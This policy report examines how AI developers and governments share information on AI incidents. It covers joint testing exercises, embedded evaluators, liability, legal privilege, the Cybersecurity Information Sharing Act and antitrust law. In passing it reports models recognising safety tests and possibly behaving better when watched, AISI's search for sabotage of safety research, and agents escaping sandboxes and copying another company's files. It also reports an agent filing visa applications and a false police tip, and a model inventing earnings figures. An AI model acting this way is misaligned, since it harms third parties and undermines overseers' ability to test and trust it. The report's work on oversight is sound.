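Several governments have set up institutes to test AI models, and ten of them, including the European Commission's AI Office, formed an international network in November 2024. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The members wanted to know whether institutes in different countries would get the same result from the same test.

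The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first exercise, for the network's launch. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on academic knowledge, on several languages and on whether it stuck to a given text. The exercise drew attention to two reasons why a model can score differently under the same name. Testers' methods may differ in small ways, such as the wording of a question, and the techniques that hosting companies use to make a large model cheaper to run can slightly alter its answers.

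Singapore and Japan led the second exercise, in early 2025, which compared how models performed in different languages. Institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts and used them to test two models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages, including Cantonese, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. The models' safeguards were stronger in some languages than in others. The automated judge was also more reliable in some languages, and its ratings sometimes differed from those of human speakers. A developer that tests only in English, or relies on one automated judge for every language, could therefore miss weaknesses that users in Kenya or Malaysia would encounter.

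The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents. Singapore led tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led tests on hacking. The participants focused more on how to run such tests than on the scores. Agents work over many steps, so a limit on how long they may run, or a tool that fails to load, can make a capable agent look harmless, and an institute that reports only the final score would miss this.

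In these exercises, several teams gave the same tests to the same models and could see where differences in their results came from, which the exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic did not achieve. But the exercises mostly used models that anyone could already download or buy, and they examined the teams' testing methods more than the most dangerous systems.

Institutes also test unreleased models under separate agreements. In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release. More recently, AISI looked for sabotage of safety research in three Anthropic models, one of them a preview version of Opus 4.5, and found none. Its researchers noted that the models still had some ability to recognise that the scenarios most important for safety were tests, so the models might have behaved better than they would in real use.

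### CISA's tabletop exercises

AI's closest equivalent to GridEx has been much smaller. In June 2024 the American cybersecurity agency CISA brought more than 50 experts from government and industry to a Microsoft office in Virginia for the federal government's first tabletop exercise on an AI security incident. Participants spent four hours talking through an imagined incident. A second exercise, with a scenario set in the financial sector, followed in September at the San Francisco headquarters of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data.

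CISA used the lessons to write a playbook, published in January 2025, on how companies and agencies can voluntarily share information about attacks on AI systems and weaknesses in them. CISA wrote it to deal with attackers, but an agent that breaks out of its developer's test raises different questions, such as who has the authority to shut it down and how to find the owners of the systems it has reached.

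The government's planned AI-ISAC would be well suited to hosting regular exercises on both kinds of incident, since its counterpart in the electricity industry already runs an exercise called GridEx.

### One evaluator inside several companies

More recently, developers have begun to place independent evaluators inside their companies. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR, the non-profit that reviewed the company's summer incidents, would have access similar to employees'. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR therefore works inside two of the leading developers.

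The companies have different powers over what the evaluators publish. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's assessors publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

METR's first published review under these terms came out on 20 October and covered Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. METR tended to agree, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and it judged the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples left out of the public version had led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

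OpenAI can read that conclusion, but not the examples behind it. Under such terms, METR can publish a general finding, reuse its own methods at the next company, and ask OpenAI's staff sharper questions because of what it saw at Anthropic, but it can't simply give one client's confidential records to another. Removing Anthropic's name would not help much, because OpenAI knows which other companies METR works with.

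An organiser could improve on this by agreeing in advance that, once the first company has had time to fix a flaw, the evaluator may describe it to the other companies it works with in enough detail for them to check for it. Each company would give up some secrecy and get warnings about flaws found at the others in return. The contract would need careful drafting, because antitrust law restricts what information rivals may exchange, even through a third party.

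One drawback of using the same evaluator everywhere is that if METR overlooks a kind of failure at Anthropic, it will probably overlook it at OpenAI too. The Bank of England has the same worry about CBEST and strongly encourages banks to change testing firms between assessments. AI companies could keep one evaluator for continuity and rotate a second.

Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about both the evaluators' independence and the state of their science. A developer that invited an evaluator in can decline to invite it back after a harsh report, whereas a bank can't dismiss its examiners, because the law requires their examinations.

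### Choices for an organiser

The arrangements so far differ in what the testers can reach, who picks the tests and who controls the results.

| Arrangement | What testers can reach | Who chooses the tests | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025 | Released models, some safeguards relaxed | Each tester | Each company published its own report |
| Anthropic's simulations, 2026 | Rivals' models, without special access | Anthropic | Anthropic |
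| Outside testers at Google DeepMind | Models before release | The testers | Google DeepMind |
| METR at Anthropic | Much of what an employee can see | METR | METR, with narrow redactions by Anthropic |
| Embedded assessors at OpenAI | Whatever the agreed scope covers | Assessors, within that scope | Assessors, with redactions and possible delays |
| Institutes' joint exercises | Mostly released models | The institutes together | The institutes |

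In reciprocal testing, rival companies test each other's AI systems. They understand these systems better than almost anyone and can test them cheaply, but they also have a reason to make each other look bad, or to go easy in the hope of the same treatment. A third party has less at stake in how the companies compare, but it needs money and access, which usually come from those companies. Reciprocal testing seems best for trying out new tests, and third-party testing for any result that a regulator or customer will rely on.

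**Released or unreleased models.** The 2025 exchange tested released models, so it could only find flaws that users were already exposed to. The worst incidents of 2026 began in training or internal tests, sometimes with models that nobody outside the company could buy, so testing released models would have come too late. But few companies will show an unreleased model to a competitor, so a government institute or an embedded evaluator is a more realistic choice for testing one.

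Outside testers at Google DeepMind choose their own methods, and the company pays them for their time. But Google's staff then rate how serious the results are and write the reports, as Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes. This makes the testers' freedom to choose methods less valuable. They should at least publish their own ratings next to the company's so that readers can see where the two disagree.

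**Who may veto publication.** A developer has fair reasons to remove working attacks, trade secrets and customers' data from a report, but it should not be able to remove a conclusion. The organiser can let the developer propose cuts and have someone independent of both settle disputes. The report should also mark each cut, so that a reader who sees that a passage about monitoring is missing knows to ask about it.

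## Liability, confidentiality and legal protection for those who report

A report candid enough to help other developers is also useful to anyone who wants to sue or punish the company that wrote it. Hoefer notes that such a report may set out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time.

Suppose an AI agent breaks out of a developer's test and copies files from another company's server. The developer's staff write a report that explains the flaw the agent used and lists the files it took. They also record that an engineer noticed an alert two weeks earlier and that her manager let the test continue. Other developers could learn a lot from the manager's decision, but that part of the report could also cost the developer the most in court.

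### Who could demand the report

| Who | How they could get it | What might stop them |
|---|---|---|
| The company that lost its files | Discovery in a lawsuit | Attorney-client privilege or work-product protection |
| Shareholders | Discovery, or a request to inspect board papers | The same, and in federal securities-fraud cases discovery normally waits until a judge has refused to dismiss the case |
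| Regulators | A subpoena or similar formal demand | The same two protections |
| Prosecutors | A grand-jury subpoena or a search warrant | The same two, unless the company used its lawyers to further a crime or fraud |
| Journalists | A freedom-of-information request to an agency that holds a copy | Exemptions, for example for trade secrets |

During discovery, a stage of an American lawsuit, each side must hand over relevant documents the other requests. Marking a report "confidential" does not exempt it. A judge can limit who may read it, but the opponent's lawyers will usually still see it. They can also subpoena a copy from a third party, such as the reporting scheme that received it.

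In the United States, a company can't withhold the report from prosecutors on the ground that it would incriminate the company, because only individuals have that right. The main federal computer-crime law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally requires that someone intended the unauthorised access. A developer whose agent gained access by accident therefore has a reasonable defence, though the manager's decision could weaken it. The company that lost its files would not have to prove intent in a civil negligence claim.

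Freedom-of-information law covers only records that government bodies hold. A journalist could request an incident report held by NIST, but could not use the law to get one from MITRE, the Frontier Model Forum or SAFE, which are private.

### Privilege, and how sharing can destroy it

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to seek or give legal advice. Work-product protection covers material that a company or its advisers prepare because they expect a lawsuit. This protection is weaker than privilege because a judge can order the company to hand over factual material that the other side badly needs and cannot get elsewhere.

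Neither protects the underlying facts. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that a company could keep secret what its employees told its lawyers, but not the facts the employees knew. The injured company might never see what the engineer wrote to her employer's lawyer, but it could still question her under oath about when she noticed the alert.

Involving a lawyer does not automatically make an investigation privileged. After a hacker stole data on about 100 million Americans from the bank Capital One in 2019, the bank's law firm had the security company Mandiant investigate. Customers sued, and in 2020 a federal court ordered the bank to hand over Mandiant's report. The bank already had a contract with Mandiant for much the same work, and the court concluded that the bank would have commissioned a similar report even without a lawsuit. It had also given the report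 to about fifty employees, four regulators and its accountants, which suggested that the report served ordinary business purposes.

After its 2013 data breach, the retailer Target ran two investigations, one to find out what had happened and another to help its lawyers advise the company. In 2015 a court let it keep most of the lawyers' investigation secret. An AI developer could do the same, but the people who write its report for other developers might then never see the most candid analysis.

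Sharing also risks waiver, because a company that voluntarily shows a privileged document to an outsider normally loses attorney-client privilege over it. Most federal appeals courts apply this rule even if the outsider is a government agency that promised confidentiality. Work-product protection is harder to lose, because a company usually has to give the document to an opponent or make it much more likely that an opponent will get it. An exception covers parties with a common legal interest, but rivals' wish to avoid each other's accidents probably doesn't count as one.

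The safest course is to write a separate factual account for the scheme and leave out the lawyers' advice. The company loses little by sharing facts that a court could make it reveal anyway. But an opponent could still obtain the account, including anything in it about the manager.

### Trade secrets, customers and personal data

An incident report may describe how the developer trains or monitors its models. A trade secret keeps its legal protection only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so the developer should get a written promise of confidentiality before it sends anything. A court can still order the developer to disclose trade secrets, though the judge may let only the opponent's lawyers and experts read them.

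Customer contracts are easier to overlook. If the agent was working for a bank, the developer has probably promised to keep the bank's information confidential. Such promises usually allow disclosures that the law requires, but the law doesn't require reports to a voluntary scheme. A developer could add a clause to its standard contract that lets it share de-identified incident details with a named scheme. It has to do this before an incident, because a customer whose files have just leaked is unlikely to agree.

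Logs often also contain personal data, such as names in the emails an agent has read. The United States has no general federal privacy law, so the rules depend on the kind of data and the state. In the EU, a company needs a legal basis for every disclosure of personal data and must limit it to what is necessary. Network security counts as a legitimate interest under the General Data Protection Regulation, but the company must still weigh that interest against those of the people in the log. It also needs a lawful way to send the data outside Europe.

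EU data protection law still applies to a log whose names have been replaced with codes, as long as the company holds the key. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice accepted that such data may no longer be personal for a recipient who has no realistic way of identifying anyone. But language models can now identify people from ordinary phrases so well that a company should not assume this is true of its recipients. It is simpler to send a reconstruction of what the agent did and keep the raw log in-house.

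### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

This Act comes closest in US law to general protection for companies that share security information with the government or each other. It covers "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures". An indicator is information needed to describe or identify such things as a security flaw, a way of exploiting it or the harm an incident caused. A defensive measure is a tool or technique that detects, prevents or limits a threat.

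The Act can protect a company that shares threat information even if the company was not the victim of an attack. DHS and DOJ's *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024) gives the example of a software publisher that shares a flaw it has found in its own product. The company must be sharing to protect computer systems or data, and must first remove personal details it knows are not directly related to the threat. Sharing outside these limits isn't necessarily illegal, but the Act does not protect it.

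| Protection | What it does | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to share | Overrides other laws that would forbid it | Customer contracts still apply |
| Liability | Stops lawsuits over the act of sharing | Victims can still sue over the incident |
| Freedom of information | Keeps the information out of federal and state disclosures | Covers only indicators and defensive measures |
| Privilege | Sharing with the federal government does not waive it | Gives no clear protection when a company shares with a private scheme |
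| Regulation | Stops governments from using the information to regulate lawful activity | Unlawful activity is not covered |

The liability protection covers only the act of sharing information. If the developer tells the government how its agent got into the server, nobody can sue the developer for telling, but the server's owner can still sue it for the break-in. A company normally has to send the information through the Department of Homeland Security's system to get this protection, so an email to the NSA might not qualify.

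The limit on regulators also has a gap. For state and local governments, the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* protects a company's "lawful activity". A developer whose agent entered someone else's computer may have difficulty relying on that protection. State authorities may also use the information they receive to develop new cybersecurity rules.

Congress has twice let the Act lapse and then revived it. The Act first expired on 30 September 2025, after ten years. On 12 November, Congress extended it to 30 January 2026, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) advised companies to prepare for another lapse. The Act did lapse again, for a few days, until President Trump signed the next extension on 3 February. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* explains that this extension was backdated to the first expiry. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily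 extends key cyber info-sharing law* that a stopgap funding measure then moved the expiry date to 11 December 2026.

The Act was therefore still in force in early December 2026, but close to expiring. On 8 December the House introduced a bill to fund the government until 19 March and extend the Act again (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*). A company considering sharing information after 11 December would need to check whether the bill passed.

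Few people in Congress object to the Act itself. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) traces the delay to Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee and wants any long renewal to include a ban on government pressure to restrict speech. Banks, utilities and other industries want the protections to run until 2035. Michael Daniel, who leads an association of security companies that exchange threat information, told Roll Call that he had not seen much change in sharing, but he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting. AI developers setting up a new exchange would be among those new organisations.

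### Does an AI agent's misconduct count?

The Act's definitions don't require a human attacker, although Congress wrote it with human attackers in mind. The U.S. Code defines a "cybersecurity threat" as an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or its data. An agent's break-in to a server seems to fit this definition, whatever its reasoning about the server was. DHS and DOJ also quote a broad definition of a security vulnerability, which includes any attribute of software, a process or a procedure that could help defeat a security control.

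Here is how the definitions might apply to parts of the invented report and to some of the real cases of 2026.

| Information | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The flaw that let the agent out of the sandbox | Yes | It is a security vulnerability |
| How the agent entered the server and what it copied | Yes | It describes a method of attack and the resulting harm |
| The manager's decision to let the test go on | Doubtful | Others can understand the attack without it |
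| Claude's visa applications and false police tip | Doubtful | The model used public forms and defeated no security control |
| An OpenAI model's invented earnings figures | Probably not | Making up an answer attacks no system or data |

The manager's decision is the hardest case. A company could argue that a weak procedure for handling alerts is a vulnerability. But an indicator includes only what is "necessary to describe or identify" the threat or flaw, and a judge could easily decide that naming the procedure is enough, which would leave the account of who ignored the alert unprotected. The Act therefore protects the technical part of a report much better than the account of human mistakes.

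Daniel believes the existing definitions could cover much of what AI companies need to share, but wants Congress to add newer threats such as distillation attacks, in which somebody copies a model by training another on its answers. That would help developers report what outsiders do to their models. Congress would also have to add control incidents to cover the visa applications.

### Closed meetings: what companies lost in 2025

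Companies can also tell the government about problems in person. Federal law normally requires officials who regularly meet a group of outsiders for its advice to open those meetings to the public. For nearly two decades, the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) was exempt, so power companies, banks and others could discuss their weaknesses with officials in private.

The Department of Homeland Security abolished the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) in March 2025. The oil and gas industry then stopped sharing its cyber working group's findings with the government, as FDD's *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026) recounts. On 1 July 2026, the department announced a replacement called the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI). Like CIPAC, it is exempt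 from the law on open meetings, according to the official notice quoted in CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity*. It will initially run for two years, and the department can extend it, according to HSToday's *CISA Announces New Advisory Council to Strengthen Partnerships and Secure Critical Infrastructure*.

Accounts conflict on the legal protections of the new body, ANCHOR-CI. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* reports that CIPAC protected participants from liability and that ANCHOR-CI does not. FDD, a research institute in Washington, maintains that ANCHOR-CI keeps CIPAC's legal protections. CISA's official questions and answers on CIPAC (2024) support FDD. They describe closed meetings but mention no protection from lawsuits, and warn that CIPAC's records remained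 subject to freedom-of-information requests. Companies seem to have lost a closed forum in 2025 and regained one in 2026, without ever having had immunity for what they said there.

The exemption matters only when a group advises the government. CISA did not treat meetings that merely gave officials information as CIPAC meetings, so a developer could brief the agency on an incident without a council. ANCHOR-CI would be more useful for developing common advice with the companies that agents attack. Its councils can span several industries, and a former CISA official suggests AI threats as a subject in CyberScoop's *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration*. The agency's director approves members and can remove them. A developer that describes its failures at such a meeting should still be careful about leaving documents behind, because a journalist could request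 them.

### Why SAFE has no safe harbour

Axios reports that SAFE has no formal safe harbour for companies that disclose damaging details. Its drafters could not have created a full one, because a private scheme cannot bind an injured outsider, a regulator or a court. Members could promise by contract not to sue each other, but beyond that SAFE could only limit the information it holds. NASA returns the part of a pilot's report that carries the name, and SAFE could likewise delete identifying details once its analysts had finished. It would have to do so routinely, because a court can penalise anyone who destroys evidence relevant to a lawsuit they expect.

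A company that cares only about its costs would compare the legal cost of reporting, R, with the cost of being found out after staying silent, S. If q is the chance that the incident comes out anyway, reporting is cheaper when:

R < q × S

If R is $10 million and S is $25 million, the company should report only if q, the chance of exposure, is above 40%. If a safe harbour cuts R to $5 million, the threshold falls to 20%. When a victim has already noticed the break-in, q is high and the company has good reason to report even without protection. If nobody outside the company has noticed, q may be 2%, and the company would stay silent unless R were below $500,000.

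Near misses usually belong in the second group. Without a victim, nobody can sue yet, so R is lower too. But if a similar failure later causes harm, the old report proves that the company knew of the danger. A modest safe harbour would probably lead companies to report few near misses that they could otherwise keep secret.

A company may do best for itself by joining SAFE and sending it very little. It gets the other members' lessons and a better reputation, while its lawyers remove the manager's decision from its own reports. SAFE could discourage this by suspending members that submit incomplete accounts, but it would first have to detect the omissions.

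In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, argues that reporting reduces the risk from lawsuits. A company that reported incidents, learned from others and made improvements has documents to show that it acted reasonably. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited regulation, warns in the same article that reporting could open the way to litigation. Both are right, because the effect depends on what the company does after it reports. The record helps a company that fixed the flaw but seriously harms one that didn't. A company doesn't know when it reports whether it will fix the flaw, so its lawyers are likely to advise caution.

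### Protecting the report but not the facts

The obvious remedy is a law that protects those who report. GovAI proposes a trial of safe harbours. On 7 December the White House told regulators to review their policies and encourage companies to share cybersecurity information voluntarily (Geller, 2026, *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*). Regulators can promise leniency only on their own behalf, so protection from lawsuits would need legislation.

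Strong protection could let a company hide wrongdoing by putting its most damaging documents into a report and then claiming that nobody may use them. Victims would suffer most, because in AI cases the developer holds nearly all the evidence. The organisations whose systems Claude entered during Anthropic's tests had noticed nothing, so without Anthropic's logs they could hardly have proved what happened.

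How serious this objection is depends on what the law protects.

| Design | What the company gains | What victims lose |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator waives fines | No penalty for an incident it reports promptly | Nothing, since they can still sue |
| Court may not use the report | Freedom to analyse its mistakes in writing | The company's own analysis, but not its logs or witnesses |
| Court may not use anything derived from the report | Near-complete protection | Evidence they found with the report's help, and possibly more |
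| Nobody may sue over the incident | No liability | Compensation |

American law already has versions of the second design. In a lawsuit for damages after a plane crash, nobody may use the NTSB's report on the probable cause, but the parties can use the factual material its investigators collected. Similarly, under the federal rules of evidence, a plaintiff cannot prove negligence by showing that a company fixed a flaw after an accident, because that would punish companies for fixing things.

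The Supreme Court examined such a rule in *Pierce County v. Guillen* (2003). Ignacio Guillen's wife had died in a crash at an intersection in Washington state, and he wanted the county's records of earlier accidents there. A federal law protected records that local authorities had collected to apply for road-safety money. The court upheld the law but read it narrowly. The law protected copies that the public works department had obtained for its application, but not the accident reports that the sheriff had made for police work and still held.

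Applied to AI, that approach would protect the ten-page report but leave the agent's logs, the alert and the manager's emails open to discovery. The developer could not hide an existing document by attaching it to a report. The injured company would have to pay experts to help it reconstruct the events, but this would be a far smaller loss than it would suffer under a rule that also barred evidence derived from the report. The developer could use such a rule to argue that every awkward question came from the report.

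A federal programme for Protected Critical Infrastructure Information already works much like this. Under a 2002 law, information that a company voluntarily submits in good faith is exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and nobody may use it directly in a civil lawsuit without the company's consent. Others can still obtain the same facts independently. CISA's *PCII Program Frequently Asked Questions* describes a programme that covers only information about the security of critical infrastructure, so it would suit a power company that an AI agent has attacked. An AI developer would have to show that its own systems count as critical infrastructure, and a report required by state law would not be voluntary.

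For AI, lawmakers could combine the first two designs. Regulators would waive fines for prompt and complete reports, and courts would not admit the report itself as evidence. A company would lose both protections if it had acted deliberately, destroyed its logs or failed to tell the victims. Near misses could safely get stronger protection, since there are no victims who need the evidence. But that protection should end if the company does nothing about the danger and somebody later gets hurt. Otherwise a company could report a flaw once and then ignore it at no risk.

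### Outside testers

If a researcher tests a developer's model without an invitation and wants to report a failure, the developer may take action against them. Protecting the report would not help if the testing itself broke a rule.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids access to a computer without authorisation, and it allows private lawsuits as well as prosecutions. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who searched a licence-plate database in exchange for money had not violated the Act, because he was entitled to use the database. By that logic, a customer who uses an ordinary account to ask a chatbot questions that the terms of service forbid probably commits no federal computer crime. But the court left open how far a contract can define what somebody is authorised to do. A tester who gets past a login or reads other users' data faces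 much greater legal risk.

Since 2022, Justice Department policy has been not to charge people for good-faith security research. The policy covers tests for security flaws, so it is less clear that it protects someone who tests whether a model gives dangerous medical advice. The policy also doesn't bind state prosecutors or companies.

Companies can also enforce their own terms of service. Longpre and Appel observe in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that these terms may prohibit "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", which could be read broadly enough to cover much ordinary testing. A developer can stop a researcher by closing their account, without suing. Some researchers therefore don't report the flaws they find, or tell only one developer when several have the same problem.

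A March 2025 paper with 34 authors, which Longpre and Appel summarised, offers legal wording that developers can adopt. A developer would publish rules for testers and promise not to take legal action without evidence that a tester had broken them. The paper also asks for a way to submit flaws anonymously, and for a central body that would pass each report to every affected company. A 2024 proposal that Longpre also led asked developers not to suspend the accounts of good-faith researchers. Keeping their accounts may matter more to researchers in practice than a promise not to sue.

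Many technology companies already promise not to sue people who report ordinary security bugs, but Longpre and Appel note that developers often limit their programmes to security flaws. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug-reporting programmes for other companies, published a standard promise for AI research. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith testing of its AI systems as authorised and not to sue over it.

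Clear rules mostly address the objection that a criminal could use these safe harbours by posing as a researcher, because anyone who steals data or sells a working attack has broken those rules. However, a developer can give permission only for its own systems. If a tester's agent moves from the model it is supposed to examine to another company's website, as the agents in Trajectory's test did, the developer's promise does not protect the tester against that company.

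## Antitrust law and the commercial reasons to stay silent

Even with legal protection for reports, companies would still have reasons to keep quiet. Their lawyers may worry that exchanging information with competitors breaks antitrust law, and their managers may see no profit in helping a rival avoid an accident. Companies can mostly address the antitrust concern by sharing only technical facts, but the commercial objection is harder to overcome.

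### When an exchange of information breaks US law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Competitors who agree on prices break it automatically, whatever their reasons. Courts are more lenient towards competitors who only exchange information, and apply the "rule of reason" by asking whether the exchange harms competition more than it helps.

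A federal appeals court set out what judges look for in *Todd v. Exxon* (2001). Roberta Todd, an Exxon employee, alleged that 14 oil and petrochemical companies had regularly exchanged details of what they paid managers and specialists, and had used them to hold salaries down. A lower court had dismissed her case. The appeals court revived it because of four features of the alleged exchange:

- The companies had agreed to swap the data. Todd did not have to show that they had also agreed on salaries.
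- They employed 80% to 90% of such staff in the industry, so they could move the whole market.
- The figures were current, detailed and hidden from employees. Old, aggregated or public figures would have been safer.
- Todd claimed an effect on competition, namely lower pay.

Winning plaintiffs can collect three times their losses, so lawyers tend to be cautious even when the risk is small. Passing the data through a third party does not remove the risk. Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) describes a lawsuit against turkey producers who allegedly exchanged confidential price data through a benchmarking service, Agri Stats, and used the data to cut supply and raise prices. The Justice Department filed a statement in that case in March 2026 but took no position on who should win.

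### Technical facts and business plans

A handful of companies build the most capable AI models, so market concentration counts against an exchange between them. The legal risk therefore depends heavily on what kind of information they exchange. The risk ratings in this table are rough judgements based on the case law.

| Information | What a rival could do with it | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
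| How an agent got out of a sandbox | Close the same hole | Low |
| A contractor's tests had a faulty set-up | Check its own tests | Low, unless the companies agree to drop the contractor together |
| How many test runs a developer carries out each month | Estimate its computing capacity | Moderate, and lower for an old industry total |
| A repair will delay a new model until March | Take its time over its own launch | High |
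| How many chips a developer will install next year | Hold back its own expansion | High |
| What a new safeguard will add to the price of each query | Raise its own price to match | High |

A conversation can easily move from the topics at the top of this table to those at the bottom. An engineer explains a flaw, somebody asks how long the repair will take, and the answer reveals a launch date. SAFE's draft asks members for an update on repairs within 90 days, so its editors would have to watch for such disclosures.

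In April 2014 the two federal antitrust agencies, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said in a joint statement that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Such information, they reasoned, is usually technical and very different from current or future prices, output or business plans. Pillsbury, a law firm, lists this among several statements in which the agencies accepted that competitors can serve the public by working together. Later in 2014 the Justice Department told CyberPoint, a security company, that it did not intend to challenge a platform on which companies would share details of attacks and how to fix the damage.

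The 2014 statement deals with cyberattacks, so it may not cover an agent that files false visa applications. But the agencies' reasoning applies to that case too, because a rival can't use a report of an agent's misbehaviour to set its prices.

### The safety zone that the agencies withdrew

Until 2023, companies could also check a survey against fixed numbers. In policy statements for the health-care industry, the agencies had promised that, barring extraordinary circumstances, they would not challenge a survey of prices or wages that met these conditions:

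- A third party ran it.
- The data were more than three months old.
- At least five organisations contributed to every published figure.
- No contributor accounted for more than 25% of any figure.
- Nobody could work out what a particular contributor charged or paid.

Lawyers in other industries borrowed the same numbers. The Justice Department withdrew the statements in February 2023, and the FTC followed in July. In December 2024 both agencies withdrew their general guidelines from 2000 on collaboration between competitors. According to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), they said, among other reasons, that the guidelines did not reflect decades of newer court decisions and relied partly on policy statements the agencies had already withdrawn.

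A few large AI developers would have struggled to meet the old test. Suppose six of them had 30, 12, 8, 5, 3 and 2 sandbox escapes in a quarter. The largest contributor would account for half of the total, twice the permitted share. If only four of the six run agents that can make purchases, a separate figure for those agents would have too few contributors. A three-month wait would also be far too long for a warning about a flaw that agents are already exploiting.

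The test was meant for exchanges of information about prices and wages, and failing it never made an exchange illegal. Developers could reasonably have shared counts of sandbox escapes without relying on it. Its loss would matter more if they wanted to compare what they pay safety researchers or spend on testing.

### What guidance stands now

As of early December 2026, companies still have the court decisions for guidance, along with the 2014 statement, which the agencies do not appear to have withdrawn. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 also exempts exchanges of cyber threat indicators from antitrust law while it remains in force. For anything else, a company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter or the FTC for an advisory opinion on a specific plan. A business review letter states only whether the department currently intends to sue, so it does not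 stop a private plaintiff from suing.

The agencies began work on new guidelines in February 2026. In their request for comments, DOJ and FTC (2026) concede that the 2024 withdrawal "left the industry without guidance in this important area". In its notice, the FTC asks specifically about information and data sharing. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked for clear safe harbours for joint work on AI safety and cybersecurity. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, wanted more certainty about joint safety testing. The agencies were still revising the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and there has been no public sign of a draft since.

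The International Center for Law & Economics cites a Bloomberg report from April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun to share information on distillation attacks through the Frontier Model Forum, but were unsure how much they could lawfully share. An article in Lawfare argues that the mere perception that enforcers might act can deter a cautious company. That is plausible, but a company that would rather not describe its failures can also use legal doubt as an excuse. The Forum maintains that its information sharing complies with antitrust law.

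European Union law is stricter in that competitors can break it simply by exchanging their intentions on future prices or output, even if nobody proves any effect on the market. A company that only listens can be liable too, because the authorities presume that it used what it heard unless it distanced itself from the exchange. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines offer no numerical safety zone for information exchanges. A report that describes a flaw and leaves out business plans should be acceptable under both systems.

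### The waiver request and the lawsuit

The public argument about AI and antitrust in 2026 has mostly concerned bolder cooperation than sharing incident reports. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay urging developers to slow down. He proposed that developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He conceded that some of this was "legally challenging" and would need government support. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) quotes his request that the government "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that his company did not need to wait for an exemption or new legislation before starting work.

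Three days after the essay, Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that he was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. The companies' request seems to have grown. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

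Some critics think the companies do not need an antitrust exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for one a ruse. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues more mildly that developers already have several legal routes to joint safety work, with different degrees of protection and oversight. Miller advises companies for a living, so the argument is some evidence of what other lawyers would approve.

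On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They allege that the companies agreed to slow development, which would make subscriptions less valuable. Their main evidence is the public replies to Amodei's essay from the other companies' leaders on the day it appeared. The complaint also traces the alleged coordination back to a statement that senior employees signed in July (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for rules or an exemption.

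No ruling has been publicly reported as of early December, so no court appears to have tested these claims. The plaintiffs may find it hard to prove an agreement. Several executives publicly supported an idea, but the replies Fortune describes set no date, limit or penalty.

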